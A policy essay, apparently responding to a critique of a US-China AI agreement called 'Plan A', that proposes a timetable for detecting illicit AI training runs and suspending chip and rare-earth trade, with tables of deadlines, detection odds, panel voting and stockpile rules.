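*Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that *Plan A* has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. It quotes a passage from the plan, set in 2031, in which a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI models to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that also binds the United States. The critique says that agreements exist to narrow such contests, and that no government would expose its economy to a rival without knowing what steps come before destruction. A reply on behalf of the *Plan A* team says that the team debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better procedure, but that even the loose version is better than no deal.

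A pact based on chips and minerals would need such steps too. The following example, with invented deadlines, has an ordinary timetable for matters such as late declarations and an urgent one for signs of a large forbidden training run.

| Step | Ordinary | Urgent | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 14 days | 3 days | The accused government answers the evidence |
| Inspection | 30 days | 10 days | Inspectors visit the sites and count the chips |
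| Finding | 14 days | 5 days | A panel decides whether there was a violation |
| Partial suspension | Begins 7 days later | Begins 2 days later | Suppliers accept no new orders |
| Full suspension | Begins 45 days later | Begins 15 days later | Deliveries on existing orders stop too |
| Shortage | 60 days later | 30 days later | The target's stocks run out |
| **Total from alarm to shortage** | **170 days** | **65 days** | |

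Suppose the annual count shows 10,000 chips missing in China, about three times the inspectors' margin of error, and satellite images show unusual activity at an undeclared site. Under the urgent timetable, China has three days to explain, and inspectors have ten more to visit. If the panel finds a violation on day 18, foreign suppliers stop taking Chinese orders for chips, memory and machine parts on day 20 and stop deliveries on day 35. If the missing chips were American, China would stop orders and deliveries of rare earths, magnets and gallium on the same schedule.

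Discovering a cheater and completing the procedure must both fit within the response window. In Gan's model of a pause, that window starts at twelve months if a follower cheats and is at most six months between equal rivals. The next table subtracts the procedure's length from each window and gives the chance of discovering a cheater in the remaining time, with the most monitoring that either country in the model would pay for.

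| Response window | Timetable | Days left for discovery | Chance of discovery in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Ordinary | 195 | 30% |
| 12 months | Urgent | 300 | 42% |
| 6 months | Ordinary | 12 | 2% |
| 6 months | Urgent | 117 | 19% |

With a trade loss of 0.1, the more realistic size in the earlier extension of the model, deterrence requires a chance of about 30%. In a twelve-month window, the urgent timetable easily meets this threshold and the ordinary one is borderline. In a six-month window, neither meets it, and neither would reach even the 22% required with an implausibly large loss of 1.

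The parties could save time by holding deliveries as soon as the accused government's three days are up. Stocks would then run out on day 33, which in a six-month window leaves 149 days for discovery and a 24% chance of discovery in time. That is enough for a loss of 1. No timetable would work for a loss of 0.1, because the window is too short even if the cut-off hurts on the day of discovery.

A hold like this need not harm an innocent country. If the panel clears the accused on day 18, deliveries will have stopped for 15 days, which a 30-day stock is enough to cover. The permitted stock should last somewhat longer than the hold, but not so long that a guilty government could wait out the response window.

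The terms for restoring supplies should depend on the violation. If the violator only failed to declare some chips, supplies could resume within two weeks of inspectors registering them. A finished training run is harder to undo, so the pact could set a fixed suspension of about three years, the length needed to outweigh the gain from cheating in the earlier linked example. Supplies would then resume automatically, which would give the violator a reason to admit inspectors during the suspension and prevent the other side from continually adding conditions.

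### Choices for the drafters

A vote on the penalty would give both governments a chance to block it. They could instead let the panel vote on the facts and have export licences lapse automatically once there is a finding. Suppose the panel has seven members, two from each power and three from supplier states, and a finding takes four votes. Neither power could then secure or block a finding without at least two of the supplier states' members. *Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that either power would hand the deciding votes to other countries. Beijing would certainly object if all three of those members came from American allies, so it might insist on choosing one of them.

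The parties also have to decide how much trade to stop. A narrow cut-off costs the country imposing it less, which makes the threat more credible. China's minerals are poorly suited to a narrow cut-off aimed at AI, but a switch that could disable new American chips would give China a better tool. The parties could then restrict trade in response to late declarations and refused inspections. If they suspected a training run, they could temporarily withhold the codes the chips need to run.

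The timetable above works only if the pact limits stockpiles. American companies with a year's supply of magnets, as some carmakers have, could outlast either response window. Inspectors could check warehouses more easily than data centres, but the Pentagon would not let China limit its reserves. If the pact exempted military stockpiles, China's threat to withhold magnets would mainly affect carmakers, against whom it has worked before. Limits on Chinese stockpiles would have to cover memory chips and machine parts.

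Some exemptions seem unavoidable, for instance for medical scanners and for repairs that keep power grids safe. They also leak. If a share x of normal deliveries continues and the target diverts all of it, a stock that would have lasted S days lasts

S / (1 − x)

If x is 20%, a 30-day stock lasts 37.5 days, and if x is 50%, it lasts 60 days. The drafters could reduce diversion by requiring exempt goods to go directly to named hospitals and utilities.

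Supplier states would have to agree in advance to stop sales after a finding, and they would want something in return. ASML, for example, would lose its Chinese sales during a three-year suspension. The two powers could pay into a compensation fund when they sign, so that the Dutch government would not have to ask for money during a crisis. Taiwan is a harder case because Beijing would not sign a treaty with Taipei. TSMC could promise by contract to stop deliveries, or American licensing rules could require it to, but neither arrangement would give Taiwan's government a vote on the panel.
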